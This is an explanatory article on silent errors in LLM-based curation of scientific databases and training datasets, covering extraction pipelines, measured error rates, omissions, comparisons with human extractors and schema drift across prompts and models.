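# Silent errors when AI systems curate the datasets that future models train on

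## What AI dataset curation is, and when an error counts as silent

A dataset is an organised collection of records, each of which is a value or a text with fields that describe it. Scientific databases collect facts from published research, such as the temperature at which a compound becomes superconducting, in a form that programs can search and compare. Training datasets hold the examples that a machine-learning model learns from. For a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, the examples are mostly text from the web, often with a label or a quality score attached. The two kinds of dataset overlap because materials scientists and biologists also train models on scientific databases. Curation is the work of building either kind by collecting, extracting, labelling, filtering, rewriting and merging data.

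People did this work by hand for decades, but language models now do a growing share of it. Kamatchi Sundaram, Prusty and Batra (2026), in *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction*, trace the change in materials science from databases compiled by experts to programs with handwritten grammar rules, from about 2015, and then to LLMs, from about 2023. An LLM works from a written instruction and a list of fields to fill, so nobody has to write a pattern for every way an author might phrase a fact, as rule-based programs require. LLMs are also cheap to use. Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026), in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, paid less than ten US cents per paper to extract the optical properties of crystals.

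Solar-cell data has been curated both by hand and with an LLM. The curators of the Perovskite Database manually recorded about 100 parameters for 42,400 solar cells from 15,000 papers, and their coverage stopped at 2021. Shabih, Näsström and colleagues built a successor, PERLA, described in *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026). PERLA monitors journal feeds, passes new papers to an LLM, checks the results against physical limits and publishes them without human intervention. By January 2026 it had added 7,816 devices from 2,582 publications.

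### One pipeline, from paper to model

*LitCurate* (Shakya, Samuels and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that makes a good example because it logs every step. The goal was to collect the numbers that describe how minerals in the Earth's lower mantle shrink under pressure. An LLM turned that goal into 20 search queries for OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research papers, and the pipeline then narrowed the results.

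| Step | What happened | Papers left |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Up to 12,000 results, then removal of duplicates and ranking | 1,846 |
| First screening | An LLM read the abstracts | 1,030 |
| Download | No PDF for 112 papers | 918 |
| Conversion to text | One file failed | 917 |
| Keyword test | 67 papers showed no sign of the wanted quantities | 850 |
| Second screening | An LLM read the full texts | 312 |
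| Extraction | 12 papers failed | 300 |
| Export | 95 papers yielded no records | 205 |

The 205 papers gave 1,334 records.

Converting PDFs to text matters more than its single failure suggests, because every later step works from the converted file. A PDF stores the layout of a page rather than its data, so conversion can turn subscripts into ordinary characters and separate table cells from their headers. The file still looks like text after these errors.

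For extraction, the LLM receives the text, an instruction and a schema. The schema is the list of fields a record must have, with the meaning and allowed values of each. Even one number can need a long one. For a single coefficient of barium titanate, a crystal whose effect on light changes under voltage, Manoj and colleagues list nine fields:

- the value and its unit
- the property
- whether the crystal was free to deform
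- the material and its phase
- the form of the sample
- the measuring conditions
- the uncertainty
- whether the paper measured the value or quoted it
- where in the paper it stands

Any of the nine can be wrong while the other eight are right.

Merging puts records from different papers into one form, so that "LCO", "LiCoO2" and "lithium cobalt oxide" are treated as one material. LitCurate extracted volumes with 33 different spellings of their units, which Shakya and colleagues reduced to four.

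A verifier is any rule, program, model or person that accepts or rejects a record. LitCurate's software tests the form of each LLM response by checking that it has the right fields with the right types of content. Lu (2026), in *Auditing a superconducting database built by a large language model*, added tests of substance, including whether the number appears in the paper and whether the sentence around it names the right material. Such tests rely on provenance, the stored information that links a record to its source and to every step that changed it. Lu keeps the source sentence beside each value.

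Then the team releases the dataset, and other people merge it with their own data and train models on it.

Building a text corpus for training language models involves much the same steps, but the product is a selection of labelled pages, and the quantities are far larger. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Japanese project chose web pages by educational value. An LLM labelled 450,000 pages, and the team trained a much smaller model, a classifier, to imitate those labels. The classifier then scored all 24.5 billion pages of the collection in about a day and a half. That is about 54,000 pages scored for each page the LLM labelled, and any tendency in the LLM's labelling affects the scores of the whole collection.

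Later teams reuse such scores. *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents a training set of about 450 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 80% of it from the web. The dataset's makers relied on the quality filters of the collections they drew from. They kept only documents above a set educational score from one of these collections, FineWeb-Edu, about a quarter of the total.

### When an error counts as silent

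A silent error is a wrong, mislabelled or missing record that passes every check in use without triggering a warning. A hypothetical paper can illustrate all three forms. Suppose it reports that a ceramic conducts heat at 3.1 units at 25 °C and 1.9 units at 600 °C, and shows a third measurement, at 900 °C, in a graph.

In the first form, the value is wrong but plausible. Because the scan is blurred, the database stores 3.7 instead of 3.1. Both numbers are normal for a ceramic, so a test for impossible values does not flag the record.

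In the second case, the value is correct but its description is wrong. The database stores 1.9, as printed in the paper, but gives the temperature as 25 °C. A program that only checks whether the number appears in the paper will miss the error.

The third is an omission, where a record that should be in the dataset is missing. The extractor reads text and tables but not graphs, so it creates no record of the measurement at 900 °C, and the dataset has no empty row to show the gap.

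Similar errors occur in text corpora. A model may change a date when it rewrites a web page, a classifier may label a reliable medical page as advertising, and a filter may discard most pages written in a rare dialect.

The second form worries people who run these pipelines. *From unstructured to structured* (2026), a perspective on mining the chemistry literature, calls the mismatch between a value and its conditions "the most insidious error", because LLMs are good at spotting isolated facts but weaker at the context that gives them meaning. Manoj and colleagues found an example in their own data, where a temperature of 5 K came from the phrase "5 kV/cm", which describes an electric field.

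Whether an error is silent depends on the checks as much as on the error. Many errors are not silent. In *Schemas That Hold* (2026), LLM agents designed database tables for scientific data, and checks caught errors in nine of their 20 first designs before the system created any table. LitCurate's 12 failed extractions were not silent either, since the log lists them. The 95 papers that yielded no records are harder to judge, because the log doesn't show whether they contained anything to extract. Adding a verifier exposes only the silent errors it is able to detect.

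Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue more broadly that the failures that matter most in working AI systems are "plausible rather than spectacular". They reason that few organisations adopt a system that looks broken, but people come to trust one that seems competent and stop checking it. This is an argument rather than a measured result, but it fits curation well, because a wrong record that is well formed does not stop the program the way a malformed one does.

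Silent errors in this sense are unintended; planting false data on purpose, known as data poisoning, is a separate problem with its own defences.

### Precision, recall and the gold standard

Counting silent errors requires knowing the right answers. A gold standard is a set of records that people have checked by hand and treat as correct. Suppose experts read a few papers and find 100 facts that belong in a database, and a pipeline extracts 90 records from the same papers.

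| | In the gold standard | Not in the gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted | 81 (true positives) | 9 (false positives) |
| Not extracted | 19 (false negatives) | not counted |

Precision is the share of extracted records that are correct, here 81 of 90, or 90%. Recall is the share of all facts that the pipeline extracted correctly, here 81 of 100, or 81%. If the nine wrong records are garbled versions of real facts, each counts twice, once as a false positive and once among the 19 facts the pipeline didn't extract correctly. The other ten are missing altogether.

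Researchers do not all count errors this way. When LitCurate's extractor fills a field with a value that differs from the experts', Shakya and colleagues score it only as a false negative, so a misread number lowers recall but does not change precision. In PERLA's evaluation, the same misreading lowers precision, so the two precision figures are not directly comparable.

The gold standard is also open to doubt. When Shabih and colleagues asked 13 perovskite researchers to annotate papers, all 13 agreed in only 13% of cases, so the team had to settle the differences by arbitration.

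Kamatchi Sundaram and colleagues suggest that low precision is worse than low recall, because wrong entries stay invisible without independent verification. But omissions are at least as hard to detect. A user can check a suspicious record against its source, but finding a missing record means going back to the literature. Shakya and colleagues did that with 50 papers that they knew contained relevant data. Thirteen were missing from the database entirely. The search had never returned nine of those, so no test of the extractor could have revealed that they were missing.

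### Scale, location and direction

One pipeline in Kamatchi Sundaram and colleagues' review processed 2.4 million articles and produced more than a million records on polymers. If 99% of a million records are correct, 10,000 are wrong. Someone who inspects 50 of the million records at random has a 60% chance of seeing no errors (0.99 to the power of 50).

The average also does not show where the wrong records are. Suppose half of the 10,000 wrong records are among the 20,000 highest values. A quarter of those top records are then wrong, against half a per cent of the rest, and the database as a whole is still 99% correct. Lu's superconductor records follow a similar pattern. In 5.9% of his 3,137 records, the temperature is marked as a theoretical prediction rather than a measurement. The share is 21% among records above 100 K and 41% among those above 250 K. These marked predictions are not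 errors, but a model that audited 500 of the records found 15 predictions that the database had stored as measurements. Anyone searching for the best superconductor starts with the highest temperatures, where predictions are most common.

Direction matters as well. A random error is independent of the others, like a single misread digit. A systematic error repeats in the same direction, like a unit that the extractor misreads in every paper that uses it. Write each stored value as

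x = t + b + e

where t is the truth, b a shift that all the records share and e a random slip that averages zero. The mean of n such values has an expected error of b, and the random part shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the slips have a typical size of 10 degrees, averaging 100 records reduces their effect to about 1 degree. A shared shift of 5 degrees stays at 5 degrees, however many records come in. Manoj and colleagues put the consequence in terms of voting: independent sources outvote a random error, whereas a systematic one can become the majority, and statistics alone can then no longer tell it from the truth.

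A person who finds a systematic error can often correct all its instances together, whereas random slips have to be found and corrected one by one. In *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), an LLM drafted records from research papers, and the researchers then checked them against the sources. They found a systematic default in one field and corrected it across the whole corpus.

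### How far automation had gone by late 2026

PERLA turns papers into records with no person in between, which puts it at one end of current practice. The largest case by number of entries is an older one, UniProt, the main public catalogue of proteins. Its January 2026 release notes list 574,627 entries in Swiss-Prot, the part that human curators review, and 202,556,314 in TrEMBL, the part that they do not (UniProt, 2026). About one entry in 350 is reviewed. Much of this automation predates LLMs and uses rules to transfer experimental findings about one protein to unstudied relatives, as the consortium explains in *UniProt*. A language model that predicts a protein's function from its sequence is a newer addition.

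Other groups keep people involved in curation. *Empowering biological knowledgebases* describes a field that depends on a small number of professional curators and recommends that they continue to judge what AI tools produce. The staff of a plant-genome database agree in *Recent major changes to TAIR*, which says such tools are meant to assist curators, not replace them. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets*, which Bölücü, Irons and colleagues presented in March 2026, describes SCILIRE, a system that makes a common compromise. A researcher corrects the LLM's output on about 50 to 100 documents, and the system then processes the rest. The researcher can keep checking or export the remaining output as it is, which leaves most of the dataset without a human check.

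People no longer try to read entire training corpora. Liu and colleagues (October 2026) describe using models to select, process or generate training data as common practice. Agents, which are LLM systems that run programs and act on the results, have also begun to choose the data themselves. In June, *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that general coding agents could match published selection methods. In September, *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reported that an agent had found a selection rule overnight that beat human-designed ones. The agent in *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) searches a public library for datasets, trains a model on its picks and repeats the process in rounds.

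## How wrong values enter a record during extraction

Errors can enter a value both before the language model reads the paper and after the model has finished extracting it. Manoj and colleagues traced many of the errors in their electro-optic database to the step that caused them. The database collects Pockels coefficients, which measure how much a crystal's effect on light changes under a voltage, in picometres per volt (pm/V). In barium titanate alone, the true coefficients range from 8 to 1,300 pm/V depending on the direction in the crystal, so a wrong number rarely looks impossible.

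### Errors already in the paper

Some values are already wrong in the published paper. Authors mistype a number, miscopy one from earlier work or publish a graph whose axes disagree with the text. An extractor can copy such a value correctly and still put an error in the record, and comparing the record with the paper will not reveal it.

A more common problem is a correct value that the paper quotes from earlier work. Papers often quote a well-known constant for comparison, as one paper in the electro-optic corpus did with gallium arsenide while reporting on another material. If the extractor stores the quoted value as a new measurement, the database counts the old result twice and may attach it to the citing paper's material or temperature. In one run, the pipeline flagged 86 of 816 values as quoted.

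### From page to text

Software that reads scanned pages confuses 1 with 7 and 3 with 8, and it loses decimal points and minus signs. Attempts to repair the text can also introduce errors. An early version of the electro-optic pipeline had a step meant to fix spacing, which turned "PHYSICAL REVIEW" into "PHYS ICAL REVI EW" and the formula BaTiO₃ into "Ba Ti O", and every later step used the broken text. In one table, the software read the label "rS131" as "rS31". The digits in that label give the direction in the crystal, so the value was copied correctly but no longer had the right direction attached to it.

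Layout can also affect the result, even when the text looks fine. In *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2025) used 12 versions of five tools to extract band gaps from 200 randomly chosen papers, once from the preprint and once from the publisher's PDF. The band gap is the energy an electron needs before a material can conduct. They scored each tool by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. One tool scored 27% on the publishers' files and 18% on the preprints, while another scored 20% on the publishers' files and 26% on the preprints. These gaps are about as large as the variation between different batches of papers, even though the two copies of each paper have the same text.

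Some tools miss values partly because of how they search a paper. They split it into chunks, rank the chunks by similarity to a query and pass only the top ones to the LLM. Ning and colleagues gave such tools a sentence containing "ZnO band gap (3.4 eV)" 37 times, each time with more of the surrounding article. Irrelevant passages sometimes outranked the chunk with the answer, so a tool could find a value, miss it when more text was added, and find it again with still more text.

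Drawings are harder still to extract correctly. Chemists publish many reactions only as diagrams, and a single misplaced atom gives a different compound. *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2025, since updated with 2026 models) found that LLMs working alone could locate up to 89% of the reactions in a set of diagrams but transcribed at most 31% of those exactly. The paper's system, ChemEAGLE, uses specialist recognition software to read the structures. The LLM refers to molecules by number and decides how they fit together, so it seldom has to write out a structure. In tests with three different LLMs, 91 to 98% of the molecules copied from the software were correct, compared with 70 to 82% of those the LLM wrote itself.

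### Attaching a number to its meaning

Once the text is clean, the extractor has to match each number to a property, a material and a set of conditions. Rule-based programs attach a number to whatever label is nearby. One stored "modes 4–6", which refers to crystal vibrations, as a Pockels coefficient because the word "Pockels" was in the same sentence.

The electro-optic database once held a coefficient of 110 pm/V for cadmium telluride, although the source paper reports 15.5. The 110 came from ⟨110⟩, the notation for the direction along which the researchers had split their samples. Similarly, the pipeline took a temperature of 5 K from "5 kV/cm", an electric field strength. It also attributed measurements of a mixed crystal containing only 12% lead titanate to pure lead titanate. In one batch, it made a systematic error by assigning a default material to every record.

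LLMs go by meaning, so they can confuse quantities that are close in meaning. Liu, Booth and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-Grounded Automatic Prompt Engineering for Extracting Lattice Constants of High-Entropy Alloys*, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to collect lattice constants, the distances over which a crystal's pattern of atoms repeats. These are usually a few ångströms (Å; ten to a nanometre). For one alloy, the model stored 10.9 Å, which was the lattice constant of small carbide particles inside the metal. For another, it stored 2.55 Å from a paper that reported no lattice constant. That value was the Burgers vector, a length that describes a defect in the crystal. The team treated values outside 1 to 10 Å as unreasonable, so a range check would catch the carbide value but miss the Burgers vector.

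Similar errors occur with clinical trials, because they report most quantities separately for each group of patients. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2025) tested three LLMs on extracting data for meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials. The errors it lists include a control group of 17 recorded as 32, and the percentage of men in a whole trial (10%) recorded in place of the percentage in the treatment group (5%).

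Invented values get more attention than these mix-ups but seem to be less common. Manoj and colleagues report no confirmed case, although the pipeline held back three values because the number did not appear in the stored source text. Values inferred by reasoning models are a borderline case. One alloy paper gave no lattice constant for one composition, only an indirect comparison with a related alloy. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash worked out 3.194 and 3.195 Å from the comparison and reported the results as data. With reasoning switched off, Gemini answered "Not Found" in all three attempts. Liu and colleagues counted the inferred values as errors because they wanted reported measurements. The values may well be right, but a user of the database could not tell that nobody had measured them.

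### Units, notation and merging

Unit errors often shift a value by a power of ten. One source paper reports piezoelectric coefficients, which relate a crystal's deformation to voltage, in units of 10⁻¹¹ coulombs per newton. An earlier version of the pipeline changed the unit to pm/V without converting the numbers. Since 1 pm/V equals 10⁻¹² coulombs per newton, the stored values were ten times too small.

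A model can fail to convert units even when instructed to. Liu and colleagues told the model to report every lattice constant in ångströms. Of the 1,861 constants it collected from 2,267 papers, 310 were below 1 Å and 17 above 10 Å, so 18% were physically unreasonable. The team inspected 17 of the papers behind these values and found that most of the errors came from unconverted nanometres or picometres. In one case the model stored 0.319 Å for an alloy whose constant is 3.19 Å.

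Plotting the values reveals such errors, because the wrong values form a separate cluster near 0.3 Å. Errors from smaller factors are harder to see. For example, two conventions for writing certain piezoelectric coefficients differ by a factor of exactly two, so a value transferred from one to the other without conversion is wrong but still plausible.

Converting conditions into numbers can also introduce errors. Manoj and colleagues asked for conditions in the paper's own words, but the step that converted those words into numbers changed "below 50 K" to exactly 50 K and recorded a crystal under 0.88% compression as stretched. If a condition is missing altogether, two correct measurements made under different conditions can seem to contradict each other.

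Merging adds errors even when every input is right. In some crystals two directions are equivalent, so the pipeline mapped their labels to a single one. Some papers list both directions, so 12 records included the same measurement twice. Double counting also happens when a team downloads one paper under two filenames.

### Measured error rates

The latest run of the electro-optic pipeline used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and extracted 816 candidate values from 43 papers. Automatic rules accepted 414 of these, held 215 for review and rejected 187. The 402 values held or rejected are not necessarily errors, since 137 were flagged as describing a property that the database does not cover, and many others had unusual but possibly correct labels.

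To find errors the rules had missed, the team compared all 112 accepted values from three papers with a reference compiled by hand. Sixty-four matched in every field, and 30 (27%) were demonstrably wrong. Of these 30, eleven had the right number under the wrong direction, two described a rigidly held crystal as free to deform, and four were ten times too small. The other 13 could be shown to be wrong without the reference. Some had labels that the crystal's symmetry forbids, which passed because the pipeline applied its symmetry rule to only one class of crystals. Others had a numeric field a hundred times smaller than the value in the text stored beside it. The remaining 18 values were neither confirmed nor shown to be wrong, mostly because the reference had no matching entry.

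The 27% applies only to the three audited papers, not to the whole database. These papers are old and dense with numbers, and one is a scan. Manoj and colleagues call the audit a stress test, not a random sample, and expect fewer defects in a typical modern paper. Values from the same paper also share its layout and notation, so 112 values from three papers carry much less information than 112 values from 112 different papers would.

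They also measured the pipeline against a separate gold standard of 303 values from 16 papers. Precision was 0.51 and recall 0.48, so about half of the values the pipeline produced failed to match in at least one field. In an earlier run, precision was 0.74 when only the number had to be right, and nearly half of the false positives were correct numbers in the wrong place. For this database, the pipeline had more trouble identifying what a number referred to than reading it correctly.

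The other studies used different models and different definitions of an error.

| Study | Data | Models | Sample | Reference standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manoj and colleagues | Crystal properties | GPT-4o | 16 papers | 303 values read by hand | Precision 51%, recall 48% |
| Ning and colleagues | Band gaps | Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Kimi-k1.5 and two pre-LLM tools | 200 random papers | 220 records extracted by two researchers | Best precision 53%; best recall 20%, from a different tool |
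| Liu and colleagues | Lattice constants | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46 papers, without the unreasonable values | 44 alloys found by hand | Precision 87%, recall 93% |
| Chen and colleagues | Reaction diagrams | ChemEAGLE with Gemini 3.7 Flash | 424 diagrams | 3,613 reactions annotated by four chemists | F1 82%; 18% of output reactions wrong |
| Li and colleagues | Statistical results of trials | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 | 58 trials | Hand extraction checked by two researchers | Precision 81–95%, recall 21–76% |

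All the models in the table except Gemini 3.7 Flash date from early 2025 or before, so they are old by late 2026. How strictly each study scored errors matters as much as the models' age. Ning and colleagues counted "1.45 eV" as wrong if the paper had "about 1.45 eV". Liu and colleagues excluded unit errors before they measured precision, so their 87% reflects only errors within the normal range. Six of the 47 alloy records they checked had a wrong lattice constant or did not belong in the category. One of the six was a computed result stored as an experimental one.

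Ning and colleagues also sorted the wrong records from all 12 tools into seven classes. A record could fall into two of them.

| Error in the extracted record | Count |
|---|---|
| The number is in the paper but is not a band gap | 461 |
| The material is in the paper, but no band gap is given for it | 394 |
| The description of the material is incomplete | 294 |
| The material or the value is not in the paper | 265 |
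| A qualifier such as "about" is missing | 114 |
| The unit is wrong | 40 |
| Two materials have each other's values | 14 |

Most of these errors are failures to connect a number with the right material or property. But the three tools that ran Llama 2, a model from 2023, produced 712 of the 1,126 wrong records, so the counts reflect that model more than current ones. The 265 invented entries in particular may not be typical of current models.

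Newer models do better on the easier tasks. When Liu and colleagues gave the same 46 papers to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it returned no false records and made four errors, one of them a missed alloy. GPT-5 returned three false records among 42. Shabih and colleagues tested models on 101 solar cells from 20 papers and measured precision above 90% for Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4.1, but GPT-5, a later model, did worse than these three. Reaction diagrams remained difficult in 2026. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent running on Claude Sonnet 5, reached an F1 of only 48% with all of ChemEAGLE's tools. ChemEAGLE's most common remaining error, at 43%, was a misread structure, which usually gives a valid but wrong molecule.

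Error rates also vary by type of data within a single paper. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* tested models that are now old on 36 clinical studies. ChatGPT-4o extracted 82% of background fields, such as patient characteristics, without error, but only 64% of outcome fields. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, which covers health economics, AI-assisted extraction got 25% of cost figures wrong, compared with 9% of patient characteristics.

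### Omissions

When an extractor skips a table, it creates no row, no source link and no outlier in a plot. Rules that inspect records cannot detect the omission, because they run only on what the extractor found.

Liu and colleagues' first prompt led to an omission that would have been very hard to notice from the output. They tested it on seven papers describing a total of 22 alloys, and the model returned seven records. The prompt's example contained a single alloy, and the model took one alloy from each paper. Every paper was represented and the recorded lattice constants were right, but 73% of the data was missing. After the team had an LLM rewrite the prompt using the experts' answers, recall rose above 90%.

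In Li and colleagues' trial data, 88% of about 22,000 errors were missing fields, 10% were wrong values and under 1% were wrong units. The models could have extracted much of the missing information. When the prompt named the outcomes that mattered for each medical topic, Gemini's recall for statistical results rose from 45% to 76%. Asking a model to review its own answers added less than two percentage points on average.

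Reported recall can also overstate how many of the published values an extractor finds. In the band-gap study, the researchers left graphs out of the reference records, so missing the values in graphs did not lower a tool's recall. Tables held 82 of the 220 reference records, but only two of the five tools could read tables.

An empty field is harder to interpret than a missing row, because the paper may not contain the information. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) measured how often extractors leave a field empty when it should be filled. The extractors had to describe machine-learning datasets in Croissant, a standard format with 30 fields. Twenty of these cover what the standard calls responsible AI, including how people collected and labelled the data and what its limitations are. An empty field was often correct, since 36% of these responsible-AI fields had no documented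 value in the 102 papers that human annotators checked.

Of the fields that the paper documented, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left 2.4% empty when it read the whole paper in one pass. Four agent designs, which split the work into several steps or calls, left between 10.9% and 14.8% empty. For five of 13 empty fields examined from one design, another part of the system had found the information but filed it under a different field. The design with the most empty fields was also the most cautious, because it deleted long answers when it could not find their supporting quotation in the paper.

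Format checks don't catch these omissions, because an empty field is valid. Fewer than 1% of the extractions broke the format's rules. The true omission rates may be somewhat higher, because the annotators corrected drafts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of starting from a blank form, and they could have overlooked what the drafts had left out. Of the errors that annotators marked in those drafts, 43% were incomplete answers, 19.5% were answers in the wrong place and 9.7% were invented answers.

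Reducing omissions can introduce more wrong values. When Manoj and colleagues had their pipeline read images of the pages as well as the text, recall rose from 0.37 to 0.43 and precision fell from 0.46 to 0.38. They rejected the change, though a team that cares more about coverage could reasonably have kept it.

### How often people make the same errors

People who extract data by hand make many errors too, and the best evidence comes from medicine. Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, reviewed six studies. In one (Horton and colleagues, 2010), the median extractor got 24 to 28% of items wrong, including 10 to 14 percentage points from omissions, and the rates were about the same for beginners and experienced extractors. In another, 63% of 27 meta-analyses had an error in at least one of the two trials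 that the researchers checked. The review also contains an error, since its table reports a p-value of 0.308 for omissions and its text reports the same value for inaccuracies.

*Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* cites a more recent investigation of 201 reviews of side effects, in which the error rate was lower, at 17% (1,762 of 10,386). In one comparison that Mathes and colleagues cover, two people extracting data independently made significantly fewer errors than one person extracting and a second checking, but they took 49 minutes longer on average.

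Some of these errors are differences of judgement. *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* examines three teams' reviews of the same eight trials of hip replacement. According to Mathes and colleagues, two of the teams selected a different result from the third in 8 to 42% of comparisons, depending on the outcome, and had inaccurate numbers in 8 to 17%. Definitions cause similar problems in the reference standards used to grade LLMs. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* reports that an audit of the label "data sharing", which two trained people had assigned independently, led to corrections in about a third of the cases.

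By these figures, an LLM that gets a quarter of the fields wrong is about as accurate as a trained person extracting data from a clinical trial alone. In the health-economics study above, 73% of AI-assisted extractions were accurate and 8% were missing, and Horton's extractors did about as well. The older models that Li and colleagues tested were much worse than people at finding statistical results, but not obviously worse at copying the ones they found. People are clearly more accurate at reading reaction diagrams. Chemists working by hand reached 98.4% accuracy on the set where 18% of ChemEAGLE's output was wrong.

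Human-curated databases also contain more errors than their reputation suggests. *Self-Driving Datasets* (2026) compared four of them with values that an LLM system had extracted from the literature. Human reviewers examined the disagreements and confirmed errors in more than 5% of the labels in every database and in more than 19% of those in B3DB, which records whether molecules pass from the blood into the brain. These are minimum rates, because nobody checked the labels on which the database and the system agreed. LLM judges, which agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, found errors in fewer than 10% of the system's own extractions. The comparison somewhat favours the system, because one rate concerns the final label of a molecule and the other a single extraction, and because the judges saw only what the system had extracted, so its omissions were not counted.

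Two extraction methods with similar error rates can still damage a dataset in different ways. An LLM applies the same logic to every paper, which Shabih and colleagues count as an advantage. This does improve consistency, but it also makes the LLM's errors more likely to be systematic.

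## Schema drift: when a field changes its meaning

Suppose a hospital database has a column for whether a patient smokes, which an AI model fills in from doctors' notes. In January, the model enters "no" only when the notes say the patient does not smoke. In March, a new model also enters "no" when the notes never mention smoking. Both batches pass the format check because "no" is an allowed value. But the column now mixes non-smokers with patients whose smoking status is unknown, and anyone comparing the two months will see a rise in non-smokers that never happened.

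Schema drift is an unrecorded change in what a field means or in how the pipeline fills it. Unlike a misread unit, which makes one record wrong, drift can make a column useless for comparing records even when each record is defensible on its own.

### Four causes

Sometimes a data source changes its format. In *O-Funnel*, Mustafa (2026) simulated this with 34,989 records from PubMed, an index of medical papers. Handwritten text patterns extracted the wanted fields perfectly, with an F1 of 1.00, but F1 fell to 0.20 after Mustafa renamed five elements of the format. A pattern that no longer fits usually returns nothing or picks up a similar value nearby, without an error message.

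LLMs depend less on exact names, but a change of layout can still cause errors. *Format-Constraint Coupling in Knowledge Graph Construction from Statistical Tables* (2026) describes tests in which an LLM received plain table text with a schema made for a different layout. On one dataset, 43.6% of the responses were empty. In other cases, the LLM stored numbers such as populations as separate entries, not linked to any country.

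Reporting conventions can differ even when the format stays the same. A superconductor loses its resistance over a range of temperatures. Manoj and colleagues note that researchers may report the start of that range, its midpoint or the temperature at which resistance reaches zero. If newer papers favour a different convention, the column's meaning shifts even though the extractor copies every number correctly.

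Teams also revise their own prompts and schemas, often for good reasons. *PARSE* (Shrimal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used an LLM to rewrite schemas so that other LLMs could follow them more easily. About 55% of its changes reorganised the structure and 34% expanded the descriptions of fields. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, accuracy on a set of web pages rose from 24.5% to 31.4%, or from 89.2% to 93.1% when the system also checked and corrected its output. Generated code then converts the new output back to the original format so that existing programs keep working, but this can also hide the revision. If a new description widens or narrows what a field covers, records from before and after the change still appear under the same column name.

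The model can change too, because many pipelines send their documents to a hosted model that its provider can update or withdraw. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) lists recent cases. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down a version of GPT-4.1, and from 8 October Google routed requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to version 3.8. Such changes appear in changelogs and on deprecation pages, but not in the model's responses.

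A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% in three months, without any change of version. A shift in how a model applies a label is much easier to miss than code that does not run.

A model can use different labels for the same thing within one run. Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *Attention Is Not Retention*, gave three models ten facts in ordinary sentences and asked them to write each one as an entity, a field name and a value. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the field name the researchers expected in 70% of cases, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini in 50 to 70%. In one mismatch, Claude wrote "was_born_in" instead of "birth_place", so a search for "birth_place" would miss that record. The researchers set sampling randomness to zero, so it does not explain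 the variation.

This test is small. Because the prompt did not list the expected names, the scores partly reflect how well a model guesses a name rather than whether it keeps using the same one.

### The discharge-summary study

*Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026) has the best measurements of drift from prompts and models. Murin used discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves hospital, from the research database MIMIC-IV. The schema had 17 flags for things such as kidney injury or financial hardship, each marked "yes", "no" or "not documented". "No" meant that the doctor had explicitly ruled something out, and "not documented" meant that the summary did not mention it. The model also had to pick a main reason for admission from a list of 47.

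Murin wrote three prompts for this schema. One described the task in prose, one asked for supporting quotations before the answers, and one was a questionnaire. Two OpenAI models, the small GPT-5.4 nano and the full GPT-5.4, processed the same 1,500 summaries with all three prompts, again with randomness set to zero.

The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which two sets of answers agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If two prompts agree on 95% of summaries but chance would give 90%, kappa is only 0.5. Correcting for chance matters because most flags are "not documented" for most patients, so raw agreement would look high regardless.

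Murin also merged "no" and "not documented" in the existing answers and calculated kappa again. The table gives medians over the flags.

| Comparison | Three values | "No" and "not documented" merged |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts, small model | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Different prompts, full model | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Same prompt, small against full model | 0.32–0.43 | 0.68–0.70 |

Changing the model altered the flags much more than rewording the prompt did. On average, the full model was no more consistent across prompts than the small one when it had to use all three values, although agreement rose by 42 points for the cognitive impairment flag and fell by 40 for the acute kidney injury flag.

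In a larger pool of 6,500 summaries, the three prompts produced 24,523 disagreements. Of these, 68.6% were between "no" and "not documented", 29.4% between "yes" and "not documented", and only 1.9% between "yes" and "no". Most disagreements were about whether a doctor had ruled something out or had not mentioned it, which is the distinction that the smoking column lost.

The main reason for admission changed even more. Switching models while keeping the prompt fixed changed it for 46 to 48% of patients. Switching prompts while keeping the model fixed changed it for about 12% with the full model and 26 to 32% with the small one. Murin's summary of the study uses the 12% figure, but the advantage of keeping the model fixed depends on the model.

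Some of these changes would look like real trends. The small model put 44% of its tags in catch-all categories such as "other", compared with 26% for the full model. Planned procedures unrelated to cancer made up 8.9% of its tags, compared with 3.5% for the full model. A hospital that switched from the full model to the small one halfway through a year could conclude that admissions for these procedures had more than doubled, even though its mix of patients had not changed.

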